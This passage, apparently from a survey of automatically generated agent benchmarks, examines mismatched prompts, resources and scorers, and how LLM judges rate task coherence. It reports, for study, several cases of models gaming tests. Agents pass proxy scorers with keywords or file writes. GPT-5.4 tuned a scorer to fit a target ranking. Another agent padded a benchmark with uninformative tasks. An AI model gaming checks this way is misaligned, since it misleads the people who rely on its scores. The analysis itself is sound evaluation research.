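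Real files made the environments far more realistic, but the prompts fitted them less well. That is plausible, because an instruction-first method can invent whatever files its prompt needs, while an input-only method has to build a task around existing files made for other purposes. WorkBorne scored highest on all three measures, but its lead over the instruction-first method in fit is only 0.27 points, and the ratings are reported without margins of error.

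The reviewers also judged fit by reading the prompt and inspecting the files, without seeing any attempts. They could notice a missing table but would probably overlook a program that fails to start. They rated the scoring rubrics only for WorkBorne, so the comparison doesn't cover agreement with the scorer.

### What happens when a resource is missing

If a task lacks something essential, a scorer that checks the requested outcome gives every agent zero, which may at least prompt someone to investigate. But if the scorer checks a proxy, agents can still pass, as in the original sales.csv task. The scores then look normal, so the problem is easy to miss.

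An exam that OpenAI's o3 wrote for the Brookings study comes close to this second case. It was meant to test whether a programmer can correct errors in software. Candidates were supposed to run the visible tests on their own machine and enter "pass" on the answer form if all of them succeeded. The models that took these exams could only write text, so they could not have run the tests. A script that relied on the reported status would have given a model credit for writing "pass". The exam failed the generator's own review because it relied on candidates to grade themselves.

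Filtering tasks by success makes this problem worse. Zhou, Wang and colleagues trained only on attempts that scored at least 8 out of 10 on the rubric. This kind of filter removes impossible tasks whose scorers check the outcome, because no attempt at them succeeds, but it keeps impossible tasks with weak scorers.

### Resources that make the work unnecessary

An environment can also contain the answer, as in Section 1, where a colleague's finished analysis was in the same folder as sales.csv. Answers can leak in other ways, for example through a reference solution left in the container, a worked example in the prompt, or a tool that does the whole job in one call. The model may also have memorized the answer during training.

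WorkBorne runs this risk because it builds tasks around examples of finished work. For each example, its generator must decide whether to copy it into the environment, remove the parts that give away the answer, or leave it out. If the example is left out, the scorer must not check for anything that only the example showed, or fixing the leak would create a hidden requirement.

One way to check whether a task needs a resource is to run it with and without that resource. SkillGenBench does this with the source document. A strong model such as GPT-5 attempts the task first from the prompt alone, and then with the whole document. If it passes 20% or more without the document, or 50% or more with it, the task goes back for revision. The second limit is specific to this benchmark, which needs tasks that remain difficult until an agent has a good skill. A benchmark that tests document reading would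 not need to reject tasks that a model can solve with the document.

The two pass rates are more informative together:

| Without the document | With the document | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model already knows the answer, the prompt gives it away, or the tests are weak |
| Low | High | The document supplies what the task needs, or states the answer outright |
| Low | Low | The task is hard, the document lacks something, or the scorer has a hidden requirement |
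| High | Low | The document is misleading or conflicts with the scorer |

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the document isn't helping if it raises the model's pass rate by less than 10 percentage points. If the pass rate is below 10% even with the document, they treat the task as too hard and simplify it.

In the sales.csv task, removing the spreadsheet but leaving the colleague's analysis tests whether an agent copies the answer. An agent that still emails the right figure did not calculate it from the data. Removing the analysis as well would hide the difference, because an agent that works from the data and one that copies the answer would both fail. Similarly, if agents still pass without the email tool, the scorer isn't checking for an email.

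In SkillGenBench, a task that survives these checks must also be solvable with a reference skill. This last check can miss a hidden requirement because the generator improves the skill using feedback from the test cases. The skill can therefore pick up details that appear in the tests but not in the document.

After automatic checks for difficulty and stability, people reviewed 678 candidate tasks and kept 187 (28%). They looked for faults such as missing output formats, conflicting requirements, brittle tests and leaked answers, but no count is given for each. The high rejection rate suggests that screening by pass rate misses many problems that a reader can see.

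### Why a low score can't tell a hard task from a broken one

Suppose that a share b of a benchmark's tasks is broken so that nobody can pass them, and that an agent passes a share p of the rest. Its score is

s = (1 − b)p.

A score of 0.30 could mean that every task is sound and the agent passes 30% of them, or that half the tasks are broken and the agent passes 60% of the rest. Like false passes, broken tasks shrink the gap between two agents' scores. They multiply it by 1 − b, where b is the fraction of tasks that are broken.

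Repeating a task gives only limited evidence about whether it can be solved. If an agent has a 5% chance of solving it, 33 independent attempts will all fail about 18% of the time (0.95³³). More attempts can rule out a 5% chance of success, but they can't distinguish a task that is far beyond today's agents from one that no agent could ever pass.

Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, looked for other evidence. They examined the development record of Terminal-Bench 3, which covers 639 scored tasks and 28,801 runs. On 125 tasks, no agent had ever passed honestly. They checked each of these in a fixed order:

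1. If the reference solution failed, the task was broken (14 tasks).
2. If crashes and similar technical faults caused at least half of the failures, the score said little about the agents (8 tasks).
3. If the only way to pass was to get around the scorer, the task needed a redesign or had to go (4 tasks).
4. If at least one run of the reference solution was on record and all such runs passed, the task stayed as a candidate for a truly unsolved problem (78 tasks).
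5. The remaining 21 tasks lacked the evidence to decide.

Two tasks with scores of 0% illustrate the difference. On iron-codex, the reference solution passes, but agents failed 33 times after long attempts, with a median output of 275,373 tokens (pieces of text). On pipeline-tied-weights, all 18 attempts ended in a technical fault before any real work began.

These results are somewhat more favourable than Anthropic's experience that tasks with no passes are usually broken, since only 26 of the 125 tasks (21%) had a demonstrated fault. But the 78 remaining candidates are not all proven sound. For 53 of them, the reference solution had run only once. A reference solution also can't expose a hidden requirement, because its author usually knows what the scorer requires. Agents may therefore be failing some of the 78 tasks over a file name or format that the prompt never mentions, and more failed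 attempts would not reveal this.

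## How automatic generation produces mismatched tasks

Lue Chee Lip and colleagues examined failed runs and traced them to faults in the finished tasks. Following a task through its generation pipeline shows where its prompt, resources and scorer first become mismatched.

A typical pipeline has six steps. A language model proposes an idea, writes the prompt, builds the environment, and writes a reference solution and a scorer. A filter then keeps or discards the result. If each step is a separate call to the model, a later call sees only what the earlier ones wrote down and has to guess the rest. The sales.csv task could have arisen like this:

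| Step | Output | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Find a declining region and report it | Whether to report in a message or a file |
| Prompt | Find the region and email the figure to the manager | Nothing yet, but the task now needs an email tool |
| Environment | sales.csv, a file reader and a file writer | The email tool |
| Reference solution | A script that writes a sentence about the region to report.txt | The email |
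| Scorer | A check that report.txt contains the word "region" | The figure |
| Filter | The solution gets full marks, so the task stays | Any comparison with the prompt |

In this example of artifact drift, each step looks reasonable by itself. When there is no email tool, writing a file is a sensible substitute, and the scorer then accepts what the solution produces. The filter compares only the solution and the scorer, which both come after the mistake.

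Some pipelines start from the tools instead. Singh, Saeidi and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Emotion-Bench*, built 580 tasks in which agents serve simulated customers in different moods. They mapped which tool calls can follow which and sampled a path through the map. One agent filled in real entries from the database and produced a reference run. A second agent turned the run into a customer's request and added preferences, and a third described the customer's feelings.

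Every request therefore starts from actions that the tools can carry out, but the second agent can still introduce a mismatch. If it writes that the user wants the cheapest seat when the stored run booked a different one, the prompt doesn't match the run. Automatic checks tested whether each task had a concrete goal, enough information, a working reference run and no conflict with the policy. People reviewed all 580 tasks by the same criteria and found that 101 (17%) needed correction.

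A missing tool can also be deliberate. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 generated pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is meant to be sound, and the other has a single planted fault, such as a missing detail or tool, that should make the agent refuse or ask a question. Here, unlike in the sales.csv task, the missing tool causes no mismatch, because the scorer rewards the agent for noticing it.

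Accidental gaps are harder to count. The nearest figure is the Brookings study's count of exams that relied on invented websites.

### Scoring rules invented to fill a gap

A prompt can be vague and still read well, but a scorer has to return a number. If the source material doesn't say how to score an answer, the model writing the scorer has to make up a rule.

In *AGC-Bench*, Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) found mismatched tasks when they had a coding agent convert published creativity benchmarks into a common runnable format. The agent read each paper, loaded the data, extracted the prompts and judging instructions, wrote the code and tested it on a few items. Because the tasks came from existing benchmarks, the researchers could compare the agent's output with the source.

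Beaty and colleagues reviewed 155 completed attempts and ranked the failures that occurred before any human correction. Most commonly, the agent invented evaluation logic when a paper did not specify its scoring precisely. Missing settings for an LLM judge came second. The agent also paraphrased prompts that it should have copied. Less often, it drifted from the paper's task, reversed the task's direction or turned a task with images into a text-only one without reporting the change. They give no counts, so it is unclear how much more common the first failure was than the others.

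An invented scoring rule is easy to miss because the scorer runs normally. Suppose a paper reports originality scores for stories but not how they were assigned. An agent writing the scorer could count rare words, and every story would still get a plausible number.

The pipeline now requires the agent to cite a file or a section of the paper for each scoring function, and a later step compares the generated metric with the paper's before the trial run. These checks can catch a metric that departs from a rule stated in the paper. If the paper states no rule, there is nothing to compare the metric with, and a person has to decide whether to contact the authors, choose a rule and disclose the choice, or drop the benchmark.

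Even when a scoring rule is correct, the code that applies it can be wrong. Of the 35 AGC-Bench scoring programs that used an LLM judge, 23 took the first whole number in the judge's reply as the score and recorded zero if they could not read one. If the judge mentioned another number first, the program could record the wrong score. This fault affected only 0.32% of ratings.

New tasks can have scoring gaps too. *EVALBUILDER* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents seven models' results on an expensive benchmark and up to 16 hours to build a cheaper one that ranks models the same way. Each agent had to write roughly 50 tasks and a scorer.

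One task generated by GPT-5.4 asks for a Python function that merges overlapping intervals, and a stored reference answer describes a correct solution. But the scorer has no rule for this task and never uses the reference answer. It gives 0.1 to any reply that isn't empty, and all ten models in the final evaluation scored 0.1. A code-review task in the same set has the same fault.

Another of GPT-5.4's tasks does have its own scoring rule. It asks for a correction to a function that should return the position of the first repeated value. The scorer adds 0.45 if the explanation contains enough of the expected keywords and another 0.45 if the code contains the text "return i". The code check can therefore pass a wrong function or fail a correct one that names its counter differently.

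The submission checks could not catch these faults. They required enough tasks and responses, a scorer that the agent had edited, and a computable correlation with the reference scores. A task that gives every response a score of 0.1 meets all three requirements.

### Repairs that change only one part

Generators often revise a task after a trial run, and each revision can create a mismatch between parts that used to agree. In another EvalBuilder run, Claude Opus 4.7 added a penalty for answers that passed the tests but that a judging model considered wrong. The scorer saved these judgements under the task and model names. When the agent later replaced a task, the saved judgements still referred to the old version, and the agent had to delete them.

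The final scorer still didn't check whether a saved judgement belonged to the answer it was grading. A model could lose marks for an answer from an earlier trial, while a model with no saved judgements could not receive the penalty.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDataBench*, examined this kind of revision in training tasks. They gave an agent an existing task and the records of six attempts at it by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The agent had to write a new task, with its own scorer, that tested the weaknesses seen in those attempts and that DeepSeek-V4-Pro would solve only some of the time. Five agents each wrote 48 tasks.

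The researchers read every authoring session and listed faults that occurred with all five agents, though they did not count them. When an agent tested a draft, it typically used the result to decide on an edit and then delivered the edited version untested, so the pass rate it had measured was for the draft and not the delivered task. The agents also routinely checked that their scorers rejected some wrong answers, but not that the scorers enforced everything they were supposed to.

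Agents also added a condition to make a task harder and then explained it in the prompt to keep the task fair, which made the task easy again. Leaving the explanation out could have created a hidden requirement, so an author who makes a task hard by withholding information has to choose between an unfair task and an easy one.

Making the work itself difficult can avoid this choice. In a task that Kimi K3 wrote, an agent must read overnight alert emails and list the critical incidents that are still open. The prompt explains exactly which incidents count and that the latest email about an incident decides its status. DeepSeek-V4-Pro still solved it in only two of six attempts.

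### Selection for difficulty or ranking

Suppose that a share b of a generator's tasks is broken so that nobody can pass them, and that the test models fail a share h of the sound ones. If a filter keeps only the tasks that the models fail, the share of broken tasks among those it keeps is

b / (b + (1 − b)h).

With b = 0.10 and h = 0.20, the filter raises the share of broken tasks from 10% to 0.10 / 0.28, or about 36%. If better models fail only 5% of the sound tasks, the share rises to 69%.

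AutoDataBench requires DeepSeek-V4-Pro to solve a new task in one to four of six attempts. This removes impossible tasks and those that every attempt passes, but it can keep a task whose result depends on luck. For example, a prompt might allow two file formats while the scorer accepts only one. A model that always does the work correctly but picks a format at random would pass half the time. The probability of one to four passes in six attempts would then be (6 + 15 + 20 + 15)/64 = 87.5%, so the filter would usually keep the task.

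Selecting tasks because they reproduce a known ranking has a similar weakness. In one EvalBuilder run, the agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, found nine tasks on which the seven visible models scored in nearly the desired order. To reach the minimum of 40 tasks, it added 31 on which all seven models got the same score. The benchmark then ordered 90% of the pairs of visible models correctly. When Zhu, Zhang and colleagues collected new answers from the same models to the final version, the share fell to 55%. For pairs that included a model the agent had not seen, the share was 32%.

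An agent can also adjust the scorer to fit the ranking. GPT-5.4 left its tasks for one benchmark almost unchanged but repeatedly changed the marks given for keywords and answer length. The researchers then submitted non-answers made of the expected keywords, a function that did nothing and irrelevant padding, and these still scored highly.

### AutoBenchmark and human direction

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, tested whether human direction helps a model write better benchmarks. In their AutoBenchmark system, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 writes ten tasks in the Harbor format that test AI agents on research work, and revises them over ten iterations. The researchers compared four levels of direction:

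- none, so the model chooses the topic and everything else;
- one sentence about what the benchmark should test;
- a detailed specification and a selected collection of sources;
- the same specification and sources, plus advice between iterations.

In each iteration, the system first runs the model's reference solution through the model's own scorer. If the solution scores below 0.9, the model has to repair the tasks, with up to ten submissions per iteration. Muse Spark 1.1 and a smaller model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, then attempt the tasks. Five judges then assess the benchmark's construct validity, correctness, feasibility, usefulness and overall quality. The next iteration starts from the version with the lowest solver score among those that passed all five judges.

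The judges are there because a model rewarded only for low scores could make its tasks impossible. They rejected versions that selection by score alone would have kept. In one run with detailed direction, the fifth version had the lowest score so far, 47.4, but failed on feasibility. The model went back to the third version and later reached 43.5 with a version that passed every judge.

The judges also found faults in tasks with high scores. In one benchmark, files that should have contained neutral tables included notes that gave away the answers. One note listed the requested models that were missing from a table, which the agent was supposed to discover. The author model had predicted scores below 0.6, but the solvers scored near the maximum. The scores alone would have suggested that the topic was easy. In another case, a file that was supposed to hold a textbook chapter contained only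 a university's homepage.

Claude Opus 5, which took no part in the revisions, attempted the best version from each run. The question in Rebuttal Bench is whether authors' replies resolve reviewers' criticisms. Graveyard Bench calls for research ideas and checks whether earlier negative results already rule them out.

| Benchmark | Human direction | Claude Opus 5's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the model | None | 98.0 |
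| Rebuttal Bench | One sentence | 83.1 |
| Rebuttal Bench | Detailed, with sources | 65.9 |
| Graveyard Bench | One sentence | 90.7 |
| Graveyard Bench | Detailed, with sources | 84.4 |

Detailed direction produced harder benchmarks on both topics. The comparison with no direction is much weaker because there was only one autonomous run, and the model chose its topic. Part of the gap between 98.0 and the other scores may reflect that topic. The researchers supplied the detailed specification and the sources together, so their separate effects are unknown.

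A third benchmark, SilentTrain Bench, gives a closer comparison. Its tasks require an agent to fix bugs that quietly worsen a model's training. After five iterations, Li and colleagues split the run into two copies and gave one three instructions: set a job that takes hours, use complete source files instead of excerpts, and test how the repaired code behaves. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 64.2 on the best version from the guided copy and 88.1 on the best from the other. Two of the instructions were meant to improve the environment and the scorer, where mismatches arise, but the experiment measured only how the guidance affected difficulty.

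A low score and the judges' approval don't establish that a task's prompt, resources and scorer agree. A hidden requirement could also cause a low score. Muse Spark 1.1 wrote the tasks and played all five judges, so it could misread a task the same way in both roles. It also wrote both the solution and the scorer, so a solution could meet the 0.9 threshold because both contain the same mistake.

### How well models write benchmarks

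*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared models as question writers in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. Six models wrote questions for all nine sets, and two more contributed to one set. Automatic checks and a judging model removed questions that were ambiguous, had a wrong answer key or broke the instructions. The share removed ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5-mini to 14.1% for Qwen3-Next.

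For the surviving questions with objective answers, the researchers measured discrimination, which is how closely a model's success on one question tracks its success on the others. A question that strong models pass and weak ones fail has high discrimination. Authors who had more questions discarded also tended to have lower discrimination on their surviving questions, with a correlation of about −0.62. One explanation is that the filter misses some faults, and an author who makes many obvious mistakes also makes more subtle ones.

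The evidence for this is limited because the correlation is based on only six authors. GPT-5-mini had the fewest discarded questions and the highest discrimination, and without it the correlation is only about −0.15. The questions also had no agent environment, so the result doesn't cover missing tools. An author's skill at answering questions was only moderately related to its skill at writing them (rank correlation 0.37).

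EvalBuilder requires a new benchmark to have sound questions and to rank models in the same order as an established benchmark. Five agents each built one benchmark to match SWE-bench Verified and another to match Terminal-Bench 2.1. The ten benchmarks ordered between 41% and 69% of model pairs correctly, and five of them did worse than the 50% expected from random ordering. A coherent benchmark could also rank models differently if it tested a different skill, so the low scores don't show how many tasks were mismatched.

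In AutoDataBench, the main problem was that agents produced tasks of the wrong difficulty. With 45 minutes per task, no agent scored above 0.20 out of 1, and 75–85% of the new tasks were too easy or too hard for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Only 40 of the 240 attempts produced a usable task. Kimi K3's score rose from 0.184 to 0.541 when it had 180 minutes, which suggests that agents often lack the time to test and adjust a draft. But Luo and colleagues also raised its reasoning effort to the maximum in the longer runs, so the extra time may not explain the whole gain.

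### Defect rates at different stages

Several projects report how many generated tasks had faults, but they counted at different points in their pipelines.

| Source | What they checked | Earlier filtering | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 16,669 questions | None reported before this count | 11% discarded |
| Luo and colleagues | 49 tasks of suitable difficulty | Pass rate | 18% disqualified |
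| Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (SkillGenBench) | 678 tasks | Difficulty and stability | 72% not kept |
| Singh and colleagues | 580 tasks | Automatic checks | 17% needed correction |
| Liu, Zhang and colleagues | 100 pairs of tasks | Automatic checks, LLM judges and a replay of the planned tool calls | 2–6% not well designed, depending on the annotator |

The last row looks best, but its sample had also passed the most checks. The three annotators individually approved 96%, 94% and 98% of the pairs, so between 88% and 94% of the pairs must have been approved by all three.

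A generator's reported fault rate depends on whether its tasks were filtered first and how many faults the reviewers notice. Suppose 30% of a generator's tasks are faulty, and a filter removes 80% of the faulty tasks and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 100 tasks, 6 faulty and 63 sound ones remain, a fault rate of about 9%. If the reviewers then notice only half of the remaining faults, they will report about 4%.

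The projects also counted different things. Luo and colleagues disqualified tasks that copied the original and changed only the names, even if their prompts and scorers agreed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote seven of the nine tasks they disqualified, and it tended to reach a suitable difficulty by staying close to the original. Singh and colleagues counted tasks that people could repair, while SkillGenBench's reviewers counted tasks they did not keep. A fair comparison of generators would need the same reviewers to apply the same criteria to random samples of each generator's unfiltered output.

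## Rating a task's coherence with an LLM judge

An LLM judge can rate thousands of tasks against the same criteria. Unlike a filter based on pass rates, it can compare the scorer with the prompt, and it can do so before any agent attempts the task.

### How to obtain a rating

The judge needs the full prompt, including any policy, and a complete list of the resources. It also needs the scorer's code and settings, such as the pass mark and the instructions for any grading model. A summary of the scorer is a poor substitute because it usually describes what the author meant to check.

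The judge first writes down what each part implies by itself. For the original sales.csv task, its notes might look like this:

| Part | What it implies | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The manager receives an email with the right figure | The words "email the figure to the manager" |
| Resources | The agent can read and write files but can't send anything | The tool list, which has only a file reader and a file writer |
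| Scorer | A file named report.txt contains "region" | The line of code that searches the file |

The judge then compares the parts and finds that the prompt requires an email tool that the resources lack, and that the scorer checks neither the email nor the figure. It quotes the conflicting lines so a person can quickly confirm or reject the complaint. Before giving a rating, it also describes the easiest attempt that would earn full marks and a correct attempt that would fail. The *Beam Model Technical Report* calls for similar reasoning about how an agent could exploit a verifier, and notes that static checks alone can't easily supply it.

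Writing down what each part of the task implies gives the judge something concrete to compare. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), judges score a model's prediction of what a computer environment will return by comparing it with the real output. The paper attributes the close agreement between different judges to this reference. A judge rating a task's coherence has only its own reading of each part, so writing down the implications may help less.

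*Terminal-World* (2026), a system that generates command-line tasks for training, uses judges that also explore a task's files before scoring it. Such a judge could check whether sales.csv covers two periods.

### An illustrative scale

The following scale is an illustration, not a validated instrument. The worst fault determines the rating.

| Rating | Description |
|---|---|
| 5 | The requested result is reachable, and the judge finds no attempt that the scorer would misjudge |
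| 4 | The scorer checks the requested result but would misjudge a few unusual attempts |
| 3 | The scorer checks the requested result but would misjudge many reasonable attempts |
| 2 | The requested result is reachable, but the scorer checks a proxy instead |
| 1 | The agent can't reach the requested result with the resources provided |

In the earlier example, the North lost 200,000 in revenue, while the South lost 100,000 but a larger share. With those figures, the sales.csv task improves one repair at a time:

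| Version | Rating | Remaining fault |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 1 | The agent can't send email |
| Email tool and manager's address added | 2 | The word "region" in report.txt still passes, and a correct email alone fails |
| Scorer searches the manager's inbox for "200,000" | 3 | An agent that reports the South's larger percentage fall fails |
| Prompt asks for the size of the largest absolute drop | 4 | An email that says "200000" fails |
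| Scorer accepts the number in any format | 5 | None found |

A rating of 5 means only that the judge found no fault. In the last version, for example, an email that lists the drop in every region might still pass because it contains the right number, and a judge could easily overlook this flaw.

The rating can also stay the same when a task improves. If someone repairs the scorer before adding the email tool, agents can no longer pass by writing one word to a file, but the task is still rated 1 because they can't achieve the result without the tool. The improvement shows up only in the quoted conflicts.

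### A direct study of coherence ratings

*ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates tasks in which an agent works with files or with simulated services such as email and calendars. An LLM judge considers each task's prompt, tools and scoring configuration together and rates their coherence from 0 to 1. The rating depends on whether the tools supply everything the prompt implies and whether the scoring captures the prompt's intent, rather than a proxy that an agent can satisfy without completing the task. The judge also rates the clarity of the prompt alone, from 1 to 5.

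The human-written comparison tasks came from the benchmark *Claw-Eval* (2026). Each task's author writes the prompt, specifies the tools and drafts the scoring plan. The task then goes through review and trial runs on several models.

| | Generated | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 104 | 104 |
| Coherence (0–1) | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Clarity (1–5) | 3.52 | 3.38 |

A larger set of 1,040 generated tasks also averaged 0.59 for coherence.

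The comparison has a serious flaw, which Li, Li and colleagues acknowledge. The generated tasks list their scoring components, but the human-written tasks keep theirs in separate grader code that the judge couldn't inspect, so it couldn't properly answer its second question for those tasks. The gap of 0.08 might reflect worse tasks, missing information or both.

The two sets also match only in the services they use. The generated tasks came from short requests, such as one for a medium-difficulty email task, so they may have been easier to specify. The paper doesn't name the judge model or print its rating prompt, which makes the scores hard to reproduce. It's also unclear whether the judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that wrote the tasks.

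Li, Li and colleagues state that human authors naturally avoid mismatches between the prompt, resources and scorer because they control all three. In their own comparison, the human-written tasks scored lower, but the comparison can't test the claim because the grader code was hidden.

An average of 0.59 is also difficult to interpret, because every task could have scored about 0.59, or 59% could have scored 1 and the rest 0. All the generated tasks had passed a structural validator, which runs twelve checks, including that the scoring weights add up to one and that no action is both required and forbidden. Passing these checks evidently doesn't guarantee a high coherence score.

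One of the paper's example tasks illustrates what they can miss. The prompt asks the agent to restore a corrupted database from its journal, a log of recent changes, and to report how many records it recovered. The only file supplied is a text file with recovery instructions and details of the database. Unless that text includes the data, there is nothing to restore. The scoring works as follows:

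| Weight | Check |
|---|---|
| 35% | The reply contains "WAL" (the journal's type), "journal" and "recovery" |
| 10% | The reply contains "checkpoint" and "integrity" |
| 5% | A file named recovered.db exists |
| 50% | A language model grades the quality of the recovery |

A reply made up of those five words earns 0.45 for completion, even if the grading model gives it nothing. Completion makes up 80% of the final score. The other 20% is for recovering from simulated service errors, and an agent gets all of it if no errors occur. This task uses no services, so the final score is

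0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.56,

which is above the default threshold of 0.5 for a solved task. On the illustrative scale, the task rates 1 if the data is missing and 2 if it isn't.

To check for false fails, Li, Li and colleagues examined 52 runs in which an agent made at least ten tool calls but scored below 0.4. They attributed every low score to the agent. In 43 of the runs, the agent had used a wrong parameter name in a tool call. If the tool descriptions left those names unclear, the fault lay in the resources. This check also can't find false passes, because those have high scores.

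### Benchmarks of known relative quality

Koren and colleagues tested whether LLM ratings reflect quality by applying them to benchmarks that should differ in quality. They used customer-service tasks, in which a written statement of the expected behaviour serves as the scorer. Two metrics rate alignment from 1 to 10.

The first metric compares the expected behaviour with the user scenario, and penalises contradictions, invented facts and neglected goals. The second compares it with the policy, and penalises including steps that the policy doesn't allow or wrongly omitting steps. For both, 10 means full agreement, 7–9 minor problems, 4–6 clear problems and 1–3 a major mismatch. Neither metric gives the judge the tools or the database, so neither can reveal a missing resource.

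Two other metrics measure how demanding a benchmark is, not whether its tasks are coherent. One is the number of policy rules that the agent is asked to break in a scenario, and the other is the share of rules that it is asked to break in at least three tasks.

Five models generated the benchmarks: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Llama models with 70, 8 and 1 billion parameters. Each wrote 100 airline tasks and 95 retail tasks, and GPT-4o handled the last construction stages for all of them. Koren and colleagues expected the benchmarks from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to score highest, followed by those from the two larger Llama models and then those from the smallest. This ordering gives eight predictions that one benchmark will score higher than another. The judges were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2 Flash.

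| Predictions met, out of 8 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, scenario alignment | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Airline, policy alignment | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Retail, scenario alignment | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Retail, policy alignment | 8 | 7 | 8 |

Chance is an unlikely explanation, because only 4 of the 120 possible orders of five benchmarks match all eight predictions. But the test depends on the assumption that more capable models write more coherent tasks.

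A second experiment avoids this assumption by deliberately damaging the tasks. Koren and colleagues swapped the expected behaviours of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the tasks in each benchmark, and Gemini's average scenario score fell with each increase. When they judged airline tasks against the retail policy and retail tasks against the airline policy, the policy scores also fell sharply.

This is better evidence that the ratings respond to mismatches, but the faults were large. A swapped statement describes the handling of a different customer's request, which is much easier to notice than a scorer that expects one unmentioned file name. The drop in the average rating also isn't enough to tell how many of the damaged tasks the judge caught.

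A human-made benchmark scored low on these metrics. On 50 airline tasks from τ³-bench, a corrected successor to τ-bench, Claude gave average scores of 3.50 for scenario alignment and 5.28 for policy alignment, and GPT-5.4 gave 4.54 and 3.80. These scores are broadly in the same range as those for the benchmarks generated by the two smallest Llama models.

Koren and colleagues attribute this partly to the format. In τ³-bench, the expected behaviour usually states only the final outcome, such as whether the agent should approve a cancellation. The policy metric checks for every required step, so a short statement scores lower even if it is correct. As in the ClawEnvKit study, the way a task presents its scoring information can affect its rating whether or not its parts agree.

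### What one human rater can establish

One of the paper's authors also rated 50 tasks, sampled from all five generators, by the same criteria as the judges. Koren and colleagues compared these with each judge's ratings using Kendall's τ-b, which measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the same items.

To calculate it, one takes every possible pair of tasks, 1,225 in this case. Let C be the number of pairs that the human and the judge put in the same order, and D the number they put in opposite orders. Let H be the number of pairs that only the human scored equally, and J the number that only the judge did. Then

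τ-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + H)(C + D + J)).

The result is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and around 0 for unrelated ones.

| Metric | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario alignment | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Policy alignment | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Number of policy violations | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.55 |

All nine values are statistically significant. The highest ones are for policy violations, so the relevant range for coherence is 0.32 to 0.55. Without ties, a τ-b of 0.32 would mean that the judge and the human ordered 66% of pairs the same way, and 0.55 would mean about 78%, compared with 50% for guessing.

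τ-b measures only how well the judge's ordering of tasks matches the human's, so a judge could give every task three points more than the human and still get a perfect value. τ-b therefore can't be used to set the score a task needs to be usable. The sample also mixes tasks from very weak and very strong generators, and a judge can order many pairs correctly just by recognising the worst tasks. Agreement might be lower among tasks from a single good generator, which are the ones a filter would have to sort.

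Comparing the judge with a single human rater can show that it ranks tasks much as one informed person would. But when the two disagree, the comparison can't show which is wrong, or whether a second person would have disagreed just as often. An author who knows the criteria well may also apply them more like the judge than an outsider would.

*C-World* (2026), which creates environments for computer-using agents, compared people's rankings with each other as well as with those of LLM judges. On 40 queries, two judges' rankings had Spearman correlations of 0.733 and 0.759 with people's, close to the 0.773 between people. Spearman correlation measures agreement in order differently from τ-b, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the τ-b values. Without a similar human–human figure, we can't tell whether a τ-b of 0.55 is mediocre or close to the best possible.

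Using more human raters can also help explain why they disagree with the judge. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) used three for each task. On the two open-ended tasks, the raters agreed less with each other as well as with the judge. The paper attributes this to the subjectivity of those tasks rather than to the judge.

### What can mislead a rating

A clear prompt and a tidy test script can look coherent together even if they disagree in detail. In *Terminal-World*, three judges gave the tasks an average of 2.97 for agreement between task and environment and 2.92 for the robustness of the scorer, on a scale that apparently ended at 3. Those ratings are hard to reconcile with a separate analysis in the same paper, in which four judges read 300 attempts that the scorers had marked as failed and found, by majority vote, that 67.7% had completed the task.

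If the second group of judges was right, the scorers rejected a lot of correct work, and the first group missed this when it gave near-perfect ratings. Otherwise, the second group may have believed agents that merely described their work convincingly. The two results are compatible only if the first group took "robustness" to mean resistance to cheating and ignored correct work that was rejected.

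The word "coherence" can also mislead a judge. A rating prompt in *TrustJudge* (2025) defines it as logical flow, structure and readability. *JarvisGUI* (2026), which generates tasks across several devices, asks whether a task is logically consistent and free of pointless steps. A judge that receives only the word, without a definition, might give a high score to a fluent description of an impossible task.

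Even with a precise definition, a judge may apply the wrong criterion. In one example from Koren and colleagues, Gemini was supposed to check the expected behaviour against the policy. It gave a score of 5 partly because the user scenario didn't mention a limit on payment methods, when it should have checked whether the policy contained one.

#### Judges related to the generator

A judge may favour tasks written by the same model. It may also share the author's misreadings, as AutoBenchmark's five judges might.

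In the study by Koren and colleagues, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each rated tasks they had written themselves. Gemini had written none of the tasks, and its scores matched 94% of the predicted orderings across all four metrics, compared with 97% for each of the other two models. Models favouring their own tasks therefore can't explain the general order. Favouritism could still have affected the comparison between GPT-5.4's and Claude's benchmarks, because no prediction covers that pair.

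*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* tests for this bias by comparing the judge's scores with human scores, separately for GPT and Claude submissions. The same test would work for tasks. A judge is probably biased if it rates tasks written by its own model family higher than people do, but doesn't do this for other tasks. *C-World* instead takes a majority vote among judges from several developers, which reduces the influence of any one family but doesn't help if all the judges miss the same fault.

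#### The wording of the rating prompt

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured how much a judge's verdicts change when the instruction is reworded without changing the question. For example, one version asks whether a statement is "factually correct" and another whether it is "accurate". They tested 25 judges on 880 items. Because a judge can contradict itself even when the prompt stays the same, they also repeated each prompt and subtracted the disagreement between repeats from the disagreement between wordings.

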